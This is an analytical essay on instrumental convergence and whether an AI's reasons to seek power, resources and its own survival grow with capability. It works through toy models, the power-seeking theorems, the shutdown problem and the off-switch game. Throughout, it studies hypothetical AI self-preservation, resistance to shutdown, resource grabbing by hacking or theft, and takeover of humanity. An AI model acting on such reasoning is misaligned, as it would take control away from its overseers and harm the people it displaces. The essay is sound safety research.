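# Do an AI system's instrumental reasons to seek power grow with its capability?

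## What an instrumental margin is and why its size is disputed

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to use some of the same means. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve its goals, such as a person, a company or an AI system that carries out plans on its own. A system that counts grains of sand and a system that looks for cures will both usually get further if they keep running and have more computers, energy and money. Many researchers who worry that advanced AI could take power from people start from this idea, because it seems to let them predict some of a system's behavior even when nobody knows its goals.

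The computer scientist Omohundro gave the argument an early and influential form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The paper held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The stock illustration is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's conference talk on the paper. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so stopping them serves its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extended the case to resources. The robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.

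In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the argument into a thesis. He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, resource acquisition, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's goals unchanged. His companion orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so it would be useful to predict behaviour in a way that does not depend on the goal. Bostrom was wary of the word "drive" because an agent can have an instrumental reason to do something without having a drive to do it, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

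Bostrom writes that even an agent that places no value on its own survival would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it instrumentally "to some degree". He does not say to what degree, and much of the later argument is about that.

### Reasons, margins and net margins

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the same account of instrumental reasons. Sharadin writes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella. They would have no such reason if the umbrella were full of holes or if they wanted to get wet. Philosophers disagree about what "promotes" means, but on the simplest reading any help at all is enough, which makes instrumental reasons very common.

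These reasons are also only *pro tanto*, which means that each counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. If the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, though its being funny is still a reason to tell it. Similarly, an AI system could have a reason to gather resources in every situation it meets and never have enough reason to do it.

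The *instrumental margin* is how much better an agent's goal is served with some extra power, resource or security than without it, before costs. The *net margin* is what remains after subtracting the costs and risks of getting it, and the loss of anything else the agent values.

A baker earns £200 a day from one oven and would earn £260 from two, so her instrumental margin on the second oven is £60 a day. The daily rent on it is £35, she expects repairs to average £10 a day, and the longer hours would take up an evening at home that she values at £20. These total £65, so her net margin is minus £5. She has a reason worth £60 a day to get the oven, but she is right not to. If the rent fell by £10, she would be right to get it, although the oven would be no more useful to her than before.

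The comparison also has to be with the right alternative. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article on a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco. Buying it is a better way of getting there than doing nothing, but a poor choice if someone else sells the ticket for $400. An AI system's alternative to grabbing power is usually its *best permitted option* rather than doing nothing. This is the action that best serves its own goals without seeking power it was not given, and often it is just carrying on with the task.

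How fast the margin shrinks as an agent gathers more depends a good deal on the goal. An agent with an *open-ended goal*, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can always serve that goal better with more resources. According to GreaterWrong, an agent will use every joule of energy it can reach if, for any plan it might follow, another plan uses one more joule and scores higher. A *satiable goal* is one that an agent can fully or almost fully achieve with limited resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. The agent doesn't need to hoard anything or improve itself, and stopping to do so would delay the milk.

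Satiable goals can still leave a positive margin. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend more resources checking and rechecking that there really are 32. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but an agent with nothing better to do keeps checking and acquiring whatever the checks require. Some hold that a perfect maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score, acts on any positive net margin, but the question here is how large the margin is. Even a small drawback, or something else the agent cares about, would outweigh a tiny margin.

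### How the dispute runs

Few critics deny that the reasons exist. Sharadin comes closest, arguing that the leading philosophical accounts of promotion do not support the alarming versions of the claim. Gallow finds it plausible that at least some of the things on Bostrom's list would be useful to have, and adds that the claim about power becomes true by definition if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Birthday candles would also be useful if having them meant giving nothing up, but nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will have them.

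The critics object that a reason may be too slight to affect what an agent does. Gallow gives wealth as an example. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow pursue various ends, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time worth more than the money and would probably fail. The net margin is negative even though the instrumental margin is enormous.

The natural reply, which Gallow reports hearing in conversation, is that he is not a superintelligence. A far more capable agent would find resources and technology much easier to acquire, so it would more often find them worth acquiring. Bostrom had already made a version of this argument about space. Once an agent can build a single spacecraft that copies itself, it can gradually settle a large part of the observable universe with only the effort of building that one craft, provided nobody else is there.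 Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of only marginal use.

Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes that costs are low for a superintelligence has assumed something about its desires. The orthogonality thesis is a warning against doing that. Gallow's argument seems right for some costs and too strong for others. Whether an agent minds breaking a promise does depend on its desires. But Bostrom's spacecraft uses matter and energy to obtain more of both. If an agent can turn one unit of these into a million, doing so serves almost any goal for which matter and energy are useful.

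The reply faces a further complication, because skill can reduce an agent's need for resources as well as the effort of getting them. Omohundro lists a drive towards efficiency separately from the drive to acquire. The chess robot could win more games by getting more computers or by improving its search algorithm, and the improvement takes effort once but helps for as long as the robot runs. An agent that is very good at making such improvements may have less use for extra computers. Bostrom considered the related idea that a superintelligence without competitors would want only a modest stock of resources. He rejected it as "entirely unwarranted", on the grounds that mature technology would make it possible to use far more than one planet's worth of material. That claim about how much an agent could use does not settle how much better it would achieve its goal with the last planet than with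 only the first, and for the goal of making 32 paperclips the difference is negligible.

### Four kinds of capability

The size of the margin is disputed partly because "capable" covers several things that affect it differently. *Productive skill* is how much an agent achieves per unit of resource and time. *Acquisition skill* is how quickly it can get more resources or power, and how little it uses up in doing so. *Foresight* is how far ahead it can plan reliably. *Relative strength* is its capability compared with that of the people and systems that could oppose or replace it.

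The baker can become more capable and still have less reason to expand. Suppose her village will never buy more than £260 worth of bread a day. She improves her technique by a quarter, so one oven now earns her £250 and a second would add only £10 instead of £60. In a city that bought everything she baked, the same improvement would have raised the margin from £60 to £75. Suppose she also becomes a better negotiator and gets the rent down from £35 to £15. By itself, that would have raised her net margin from minus £5 to plus £15. With both changes, her net margin is minus £35, which is £30 lower than when she started.

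Greater foresight can enlarge or shrink the margin. An agent that plans only one hour ahead gives no weight to benefits that arrive next month, and Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies only to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent that plans further ahead counts those later benefits, but it also anticipates the rival who will cut prices in response or the operator who will read the logs. Separately, Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. This can change its behaviour even if the margin stays the same size, because an agent cannot act on an opportunity it hasn't noticed.

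Relative strength may matter most when an agent could gain a great deal of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. An agent with that much power could get close to the outcome it ranks highest, so the prospect would tempt most agents that maximize expected value, unless they already expect to do very well without it or seeking it has very serious downsides. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like the present one, where even the strongest individuals cannot hope for near-absolute power and pursuing power usually carries serious risks. In such a world, knowing that power is useful for most goals may help relatively little in predicting what an agent will do. Bostrom also allows that agents competing with others of similar powers may find expansion not worth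 the resources, and that an agent that starts late may find that others already own the accessible resources.

### What would help a goal and what an agent will pursue

Bostrom's thesis infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for most final goals and in most situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Gallow makes nearly the same distinction, between what it would be valuable to have and what it would be rational to pursue.

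Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish than Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal and will not always sacrifice the rest to a single one. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow if there were no chance of being caught, since Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Goal Realization therefore requires only a positive instrumental margin, while Goal Pursuit requires a margin that is still positive after counting those other values (a positive net margin) and an agent that acts on it. An argument for catastrophe requires a stronger claim, which Thorstad calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: that agents would pursue instrumentally useful things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

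The bank example works because the would-be robber has strong scruples, and it is an open question whether AI systems have anything comparable. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. The critics therefore need some positive evidence that training instils the aversion. Thorstad offers a little evidence from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was asked whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that the model can recognise competing values, but the question was hypothetical and rather easy. Goal Pursuit is about a model's *propensity*, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice, rather than what it is able to do. A model could give the right answer in conversation and still behave differently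 when access it hasn't been given would help with a real task.

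## Simple models of how skill changes the value of extra resources

An agent that gets extra resources for free can't end up worse off by its own standards, because it can leave them unused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows formally that if an agent keeps all its old options, at the same value and without giving up anything extra, new options cannot lower the best result it can expect. The instrumental margin on free resources is therefore never negative at any level of skill. Its size, and whether it grows with skill, depend on the agent's goal and how the resources help achieve it.

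Four small models illustrate how skill changes the value of extra resources. Their figures are chosen for easy arithmetic, and nobody has fitted the models to a real AI system. In each model, A is productive skill and R is resources.

All four also assume that the agent picks whatever serves its goal best, which today's systems often fail to do. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a limited computation budget and a stated number of points for each question. The correlation between a question's points and the effort a model spent on it (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match) was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three lengths. Effort was much more strongly correlated with a question's position, at −0.48 in the longest exams, meaning that later questions tended to get less effort. The simple models below give the value of extra resources to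 an agent that uses them well, but a real system may not act on that value.

### A detour to get more resources

Suppose an agent produces A × R units of output an hour and has T hours left. It can work the whole time, or it can first spend h hours getting D more resources and then work with R + D for the remaining T − h hours. Suppose also that every unit of output is worth as much as the one before (the goal is open-ended), that the detour is sure to succeed, and that it uses up nothing except time.

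An agent with skill A and resources R produces A × R × T if it works for all T remaining hours. If it first spends h hours acquiring D more resources, it produces A × (R + D) × (T − h). The detour increases output if (R + D)(T − h) is greater than RT, regardless of skill, because A multiplies both totals. With R and D both 10 and a detour of 8 hours, this requires T to be more than 16 hours. With 20 hours left, an agent with a skill of 1 makes 200 units by working throughout and 240 by taking the detour, while an agent with a skill of 10 makes 2,000 and 2,400. With only 12 hours left, the detour would cut output by a third at either level of skill.

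Greater skill makes the extra resources more useful, but it also makes the eight hours more costly, and the two effects are equally large.

Economists found a similar cancellation in education. *The Production of Human Capital over Time* (Ben-Porath, 1970) models a person who divides time between earning and learning. A more skilled person gives up more pay for each hour of study but also learns more in that hour. If skill helps equally with both, which Ben-Porath calls neutrality, the cost of learning a given amount does not depend on how much the person already knows. If skill helps more with earning, that cost rises with skill, and people have less reason to study.

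Ben-Porath tested neutrality on estimates of on-the-job training among American men in 1958 and tentatively rejected it. Investment in training fell faster after men reached their mid-thirties than neutrality would predict, though the estimation method may explain part of the difference. Heckman (2021), in lecture notes on a two-period version, does not settle the question. More skill raises the earnings given up by investing an hour, while the productivity of investing that hour "may or may not" rise.

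Unlike productive skill, the time left, T, does not cancel. In Ben-Porath's model a longer life means more investment, and in Heckman's nobody invests in the final period because there is no later period in which to benefit. For an AI agent, T is the stretch of time it takes into account, so its decision depends on its foresight. An agent that can plan reliably for only 12 hours will turn down the detour even if it will run for 100. With better foresight it will accept, even if its productive skill stays the same.

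The result is different if the agent has a fixed task and wants only to finish it soon. Suppose the task is to produce 1,000 units of output. At a skill of 1, the agent needs 100 hours with 10 units of resource and 50 hours with 20, so the detour takes 8 hours and saves 50. At a skill of 10, the task takes 10 hours, or 5 with the extra resources, so the detour still takes 8 hours but saves only 5. The time saved equals the time taken at a skill of 6.25, and above that the agent finishes sooner without the detour.

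The half-joking paper *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) considers when a scientist with a fixed budget should wait for a faster computer. The computing power that a given sum could buy was doubling every 18 months, so a scientist with a long calculation could sometimes finish sooner by waiting and buying a better machine. Waiting helps only if the calculation would take more than about 26 months on today's machine. For a calculation of 41.2 months, waiting a year saves 3.25 months overall. A programmer who could make the same code run twice as fast would cut the calculation to 20.6 months, which is below the threshold, and should then start at once. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a project that built its own specialised parallel computer, applied this rule to itself and reported that its calculations fell below the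 threshold and that waiting a year would have left it worse off.

So far the detour has taken 8 hours at every level of skill. But an agent that gets better at its work may also get better at acquiring resources. If the detour shrinks to 0.8 hours as productive skill rises tenfold, the agent with the fixed task finishes in 5.8 hours rather than 10. That is the same 42% saving as at a skill of 1, where the detour cut 100 hours to 58. The detour now helps the open-ended agent if it has more than 1.6 hours left, rather than 16. For the fixed task, the detour keeps saving the same share of time only if acquisition skill grows as fast as productive skill.

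An AI that gets better at using resources does not necessarily get better at taking them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an economic model of an AI that makes paperclips, treats the two as separate investments, so an AI could be brilliant at making paperclips without having invested in taking resources. The AI in the model can take anything held by someone less powerful. Taking from the weakest requires no resources, and the AI can use what it takes from weak owners to build the power to take from stronger ones.

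### Absolute and relative gains

Skill cancels out in the detour model because it raises the agent's gain and its lost output by the same factor. With 20 hours left, having the ten extra units of resource from the start would be worth 200 units of output at a skill of 1 and 2,000 at a skill of 10. This gain, the instrumental margin, is ten times larger for the more skilled agent. But the detour takes eight hours, in which an agent working at the doubled rate would produce 160 units at a skill of 1 and 1,600 at a skill of 10. Subtracting this lost output leaves a net margin of 40 units and 400 units respectively, which is a quarter of the lost output in both cases.

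A larger absolute gain can change the decision if some cost, such as the baker's rent, does not grow with skill. Suppose the detour also carries a fee worth 100 units of output. The less skilled agent would then lose 60 units by taking it, while the more skilled agent would gain 300. A fee of half the agent's output would deter both. The risk of being shut down for the attempt is more like the proportional fee, because a more productive agent has more output to lose.

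If there is no limit on how much the agent values output, a large enough rise in skill outweighs any fixed penalty. Even a penalty of a million units would stop deterring the agent once its skill passed 25,000. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for a dangerous form of this, in which an agent values some goal so strongly that the progress it could make might outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity. He asks for more argument before accepting that training would produce such an agent. The arithmetic doesn't provide that argument, because it shows only what follows if an agent treats a harm as a fixed penalty and puts no limit on the value of its output.

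### Complements and substitutes

Output in the detour model is skill multiplied by resources, and much of the result depends on that choice. Economists call two inputs *complements* if each is of little use without the other, and *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. He suggests asking which other things intelligence needs, and which of them run short when there is a great deal of intelligence.

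The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily a producer switches from one input to the other when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Simple multiplication has an elasticity of exactly 1. The table below gives output before and after resources double from 1 to 2, with equal weight on skill (A) and resources (R). Output is the square of the average of √A and √R in the row for substitutes, and 2 divided by the sum of 1/A and 1/R in the row for complements.

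| | Skill of 1 | Skill of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (elasticity 2) | 1.00 to 1.46 (+46%) | 30.25 to 32.57 (+8%) |
| Complements (elasticity 0.5) | 1.00 to 1.33 (+33%) | 1.98 to 3.92 (+98%) |

In both rows, the doubling adds more units of output at the higher skill. But as a percentage of what the agent would produce without the doubling, the gain falls from 46% to 8% as skill rises when skill can replace resources, and grows from 33% to 98% when it can't. An agent cares about the percentage if it has to use its own working time to get resources, and about the number of units if getting them takes a fixed amount of output.

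The row that fits best probably depends on the kind of work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers' labour in AI research. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as the price of computing fell relative to wages. Their basic estimate was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. A better researcher can design cleverer experiments and get by with less computing. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments each lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to about zero, which makes computing and labour almost perfect complements.

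The two answers differ because computing became cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive as frontier models grew. The data are too limited to show which answer is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and research computing is assumed to be a third of what each lab spent on training.

Skill may also complement one resource and replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running models. In its analysis, how much of a bottleneck each could be depends on how strongly it complements the models' capability. A very capable AI researcher could therefore gain a great deal from more machines for experiments and almost nothing from more data.

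### Output that loses value as it grows

Many agents value each extra unit of output less the more they already have. The second model uses a number, e, to describe how fast this value falls. Each time output doubles, the value of one more unit stays the same if e is 0, halves if e is 1, and falls to a quarter if e is 2. The model assumes that e is the same at every level of output. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion because e also measures how much someone dislikes risk. Output is still A × R.

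Skill now has two effects on the value of an extra unit of resources. The unit yields A times as much output, which multiplies its value by A. But the agent already has A times as much output, which divides the value of each further unit of output by A^e. Together, these effects multiply the value of extra resources by A^(1−e). A hundredfold rise in skill makes extra resources 10 times as valuable if e is 0.5, leaves their value unchanged if e is 1, and reduces it to a hundredth if e is 2.

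Whether the agent will gather more depends on what it has to give up. In the detour example, it gave up only time it would have used to produce the same kind of output. The size of e makes no difference there, because an agent prefers 2,400 units to 2,000 however little it values the last 400. It matters when the agent must give up something it values separately, such as its owner's money or keeping a promise. Suppose the agent can gather any amount of resources, each unit requires the same sacrifice of this kind, and the agent stops when one more unit isn't worth the sacrifice. After the hundredfold rise in skill, it will want 100 times as many resources if e is 0.5, the same number if e is 1, and a tenth as many if e is 2.

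The same condition appears in the economics of energy. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal had led industries to burn more of it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies this to computing, and says such a rebound requires both an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that buyers respond strongly to a lower price. In this model, total use rises with efficiency only if e is below 1. The paper expects total use to rise for AI systems that reason at length. The limited supply of human-written text kept earlier models' demand for computing finite, but there is no obvious point at which more reasoning stops being useful. If so, hardware ten times more efficient and software a thousand times more efficient would mostly lead to more and deeper reasoning rather than savings.

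People seem to have an e slightly above 1, judging by how much they work. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) reports that hours worked have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, in the United States and elsewhere, and have roughly halved over 150 years. Higher pay gives people a reason to work more, because each hour earns more, and a reason to work less, because they are already richer. Boppart and Krusell explain the long decline by arguing that the second effect is slightly stronger, which corresponds to an e slightly above 1. The United States since the Second World War is an exception, with no net fall in hours.

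If e is 1 or less, enough output can outweigh any fixed drawback, but if e is above 1, the total value of output has a ceiling. If e is 2, for example, unlimited resources could add at most 1 divided by A × R. For an agent with 10 units of resource, this is 0.1 at a skill of 1 and 0.001 at a skill of 100. Any drawback that the agent weighs at more than this maximum would outweigh unlimited resources, so smaller drawbacks would be enough as the agent's skill rose. Nobody knows what value of e would describe an AI agent, since that depends on the goals it turns out to have.

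### Goals that either succeed or fail

The third model covers all-or-nothing goals, such as finding a bug or proving a theorem. The agent cares only about its chance of success, which is 1 − exp(−AR), where exp(−x) is about 2.718 raised to the power −x. If nothing has succeeded yet, each further unit of effort is as likely to succeed as the last one was.

With one unit of resource, the chance of success is about 10% at a skill of 0.1, 63% at a skill of 1 and 99.3% at a skill of 5. At those skill levels, a little more R adds to the chance of success at a rate of 0.09, 0.37 and 0.03 per unit. This value rises with skill and then falls, because an unskilled agent can't do much with extra resources and a very skilled agent would almost certainly succeed without them. It peaks when A × R equals 1, so for an agent that already holds ten units of resource, it peaks at a skill of only 0.1.

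The formula comes from the theory of searching for lost or hidden objects, which began with the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, describes it as one of the most frequently used ways to relate search effort to the chance of detection. In this setting, R is the effort spent on the place where the target lies, and A depends on the sensor. One more hour of searching is worth little to a ship if its sonar barely works, or if its sonar is so good that the crew would almost certainly have found the submarine by now.

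The same curve appears when an AI system repeatedly attempts one problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that the first k fail and the next succeeds is p(1−p)^k. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, points out that this is highest when p is 1/(k+1). For example, allowing a tenth attempt after nine adds 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of success if p is 1%, 3.9 points if p is 10% and 0.1 points if p is 50%.

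Bae tested what this means for dividing attempts among many problems, using stored attempts by language models at mathematics, programming and formal proofs. Many published methods give harder problems more attempts. On sets of problems that a model mostly solved, the best such method achieved at least half of the improvement that an ideal division would bring over an equal one. On sets that the model mostly failed, it achieved at most 13%, because it gave attempts to problems that the model had almost no chance of solving within the budget. With a way to check answers, and records of how a related model had done on the same problems, Bae raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27% without increasing the budget, so choosing problems better partly substituted for more computing.

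Harder tasks, or a mixture of easy and hard ones, can keep the value of extra resources from falling as skill rises. If an agent's skill rises fivefold and its users set problems five times harder, it stays at the same point on the curve. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) cites findings that the share of problems solved grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, and that this slow, steady improvement comes from the spread of difficulty. Extra attempts soon stop helping with easy problems but continue to solve harder ones. An agent with a single modest goal could run out of uses for more computing long before an agent with many varied goals.

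The assumption that attempts are independent is the least plausible one here. If an agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, a hundred more attempts will not help it, even if the probability of success calculated from the formula is high.

### Staying in operation

The usual argument for self-preservation is that an agent shut down early achieves less of any goal that takes time. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a matter of logic. The argument is right if nobody takes over the work, but people who shut down an AI system often replace it with another, which may do much the same thing.

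In the fourth model, the margin on survival is what the agent would achieve minus what its replacement would achieve, measured by the agent's own goal. The agent has skill A and the replacement has skill B, and both would have the same resources R and the same time left T. A share s of the replacement's output serves the agent's goal, so the margin is R × T × (A − sB). The model assumes that the handover takes no time and that the agent cares about the results regardless of who produces them. If the agent's goal is to do the work itself, s is zero.

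If R × T is 100 and both skills are 10, the agent would produce 1,000 units. The margin is zero if the replacement has exactly the same goal and 1,000 if it has an unrelated one. If nine tenths of what the replacement does serves the first agent's goal, the margin is 100. In that last case, raising both skills to 100 increases the margin to 1,000, but this is still a tenth of what the agent would produce, so progress that improves every system equally doesn't change the margin relative to output. With the same overlap, if only the agent improves, from a skill of 10 to 20, its margin rises from 100 to 1,100, more than half of its output.

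Developers more often replace a system with a better one. Suppose the agent's skill is 10, the replacement's is 20, and 90% of the replacement's work serves the agent's goal. The margin is then −800, so the agent would serve its goal better by letting itself be replaced. This is consistent with the rule that free options never do harm, because staying in place is not a free option here, as it prevents the replacement from running. When the replacement is twice as skilled as the agent, the margin is negative whenever more than half of the replacement's work serves the agent's goal.

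Shared goals matter as much as skill in this comparison. Developers may replace a system because they dislike its goals, and they would then choose a successor that shares almost none of them (s close to zero). The agent would lose nearly everything it would have achieved, and this loss grows in proportion to its own skill, however skilled the successor is.

For an all-or-nothing goal, an agent's survival can add little to the chance of success even if the agent is much more skilled than its replacement. Suppose both want the same theorem proved, and each would have one unit of resource. With skills of 5 and 1, their chances of success are 99.3% and 63%, so the agent's survival raises the chance of a proof by 36 percentage points. With skills of 50 and 5, the agent is even further ahead, but its survival adds only 0.7 points because the replacement would almost certainly find the proof too.

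## What the power-seeking theorems say about more capable agents

Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence and prove that most goals would lead an agent to seek power. They mostly assume that the agent already makes the best possible choices, which leaves little room for one agent to be more capable than another. A theorem is relevant to capability only if it includes something that can vary with capability, such as how far ahead the agent looks or which actions it can take.

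### Most goals favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known of these theorems. The theorems use Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that chooses actions step by step. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number.

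The agent also has a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. A reward ten steps away counts 35% as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and 90% as much if γ is 0.99.

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

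POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

In their main example, an agent can shut down permanently, go left, or go right. Each direction leads to a room with two spots. In the right room the agent can stay in either spot, while in the left room it can stay in only one and must leave the other after each visit. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The POWER of the shutdown state is then 0.5, the average of one such number. In the right room it is 0.67, the average of the larger of two, because the agent can settle in whichever spot it prefers. In the left room, starting from the spot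 where the agent can stay, it is 0.61 if γ is 0.5.

The theorem does not require random rewards. Turner and colleagues prove that if you shuffle the values of any reward function among the states in every possible way, going right is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left. The right room contains a copy of the left room, so each goal that strictly favours going left has a partner that strictly favours going right, produced by swapping the rewards of the two rooms. Some goals that favour going right have no partner, because the right room also offers something extra.

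A broader result applies to agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Most shuffled goals favour not ending up in any one particular state, and shutdown is usually a single state. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

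This theorem doesn't represent skill, because it assumes the agent always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. This shows that the tendency to seek power covers a wider range of agents, but not that it gets stronger as agents improve.

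### What one more option is worth

The theorem counts the goals that favour going right. A goal that favours it by a millionth of a point counts as much as one that favours it by half a point, so the result doesn't indicate how large the instrumental advantage of going right is.

Suppose an agent has n options, each worth a random number between 0 and 1. The best one is worth n/(n+1) on average. Going from 99 options to 100 raises that average by about 0.0001. Shutdown, which leaves a single option, lowers it by 0.17 for an agent that had 2 options and by 0.49 for an agent that had 100. As an agent gains options, it can therefore have more to lose from shutdown and less to gain from another option.

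The exact figures depend on the assumption that no option is worth more than 1. If values instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no upper limit, the hundredth option adds 0.01, and falling from 100 options to one subtracts 4.2. The pattern is the same, but the gain from each additional option shrinks much more slowly.

An agent can gain options by becoming more skilled as well as by acquiring things. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues adapt POWER to agents that don't know the best way to act. Their example has five possible final states. An agent that knows nothing acts at random, one that has learned a little can reach any of three states, and one that understands its world fully can reach all five. If each state had a random reward between 0 and 1, the three agents would average 0.5, 0.75 and 0.83. Shutdown is worth 0.5 to each of them, so the advantage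 of survival over shutdown grows with productive skill, from 0 to 0.25 to 0.33.

Skill also changes which positions are worth having. Two of the five states are behind something like a combination lock, and only one of an astronomical number of actions leads to each. The agent with partial knowledge does better on the side without the lock, where it can choose between two states (0.67 against 0.5), while the fully informed agent does better on the locked side, where it can choose among three (0.75 against 0.67). A more capable agent might therefore seek forms of power that are useless to a weaker one.

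Even an optimal agent often has no reason to choose the more powerful position. In another of their examples, one route leads to a place with a POWER of 0.75 and the other to a place with a POWER of 0.67. The first route gives access to one more destination, but for two thirds of random goals the agent does better on the second, which leads directly to the destination the agent wants.

### Looking further ahead

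The right room's advantage grows with the agent's patience. An agent with γ close to 0 cares only about the next step. In each room, it can reach either of two spots from the starting spot above, so both rooms have a POWER of 0.67. As γ approaches 1, the left room's POWER falls to 0.58 because the agent can't stay in one of the spots there, which gives the right room an advantage of 0.08.

But γ is part of the agent's preferences and foresight is a capability, so an agent could care a great deal about the next century without being able to predict next week. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent that has estimated its model of the world from limited data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it cares about. With a longer horizon, the agent has more candidate plans and is more likely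 to pick one that looks good only because its model is wrong.

Suppose an agent predicts each step of a plan correctly 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the plan. A 20-step plan works only 36% of the time. With 99% accuracy per step, it works 82% of the time. An agent that predicts more accurately can sensibly plan further ahead, and will then give more weight to power that becomes useful later, even if its goals have not changed.

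How much an agent gains from planning further ahead depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the rewards and the world that limit how much an agent with an accurate model loses by planning over a short horizon. If that loss is small, greater foresight would give the agent little extra reason to seek power.

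In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers how to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they have to sacrifice something they value, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

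For example, suppose shutdown would deprive an agent of one unit of reward at every step from the next one onwards. With a discount factor of γ, the agent would give up as much as γ/(1 − γ) units now to stay on, which is 9 units if γ is 0.9 and 99 if it is 0.99. A more patient agent would likewise give up more to be shut down if it preferred that, perhaps because a better replacement would take over its work.

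### Knowing what people want

More information can also weaken an agent's reason to accept human control. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot wants what a human wants, but it isn't sure whether an action would be good for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human is rational and knows what the action is worth, they will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so waiting replaces every bad result with a result worth zero.

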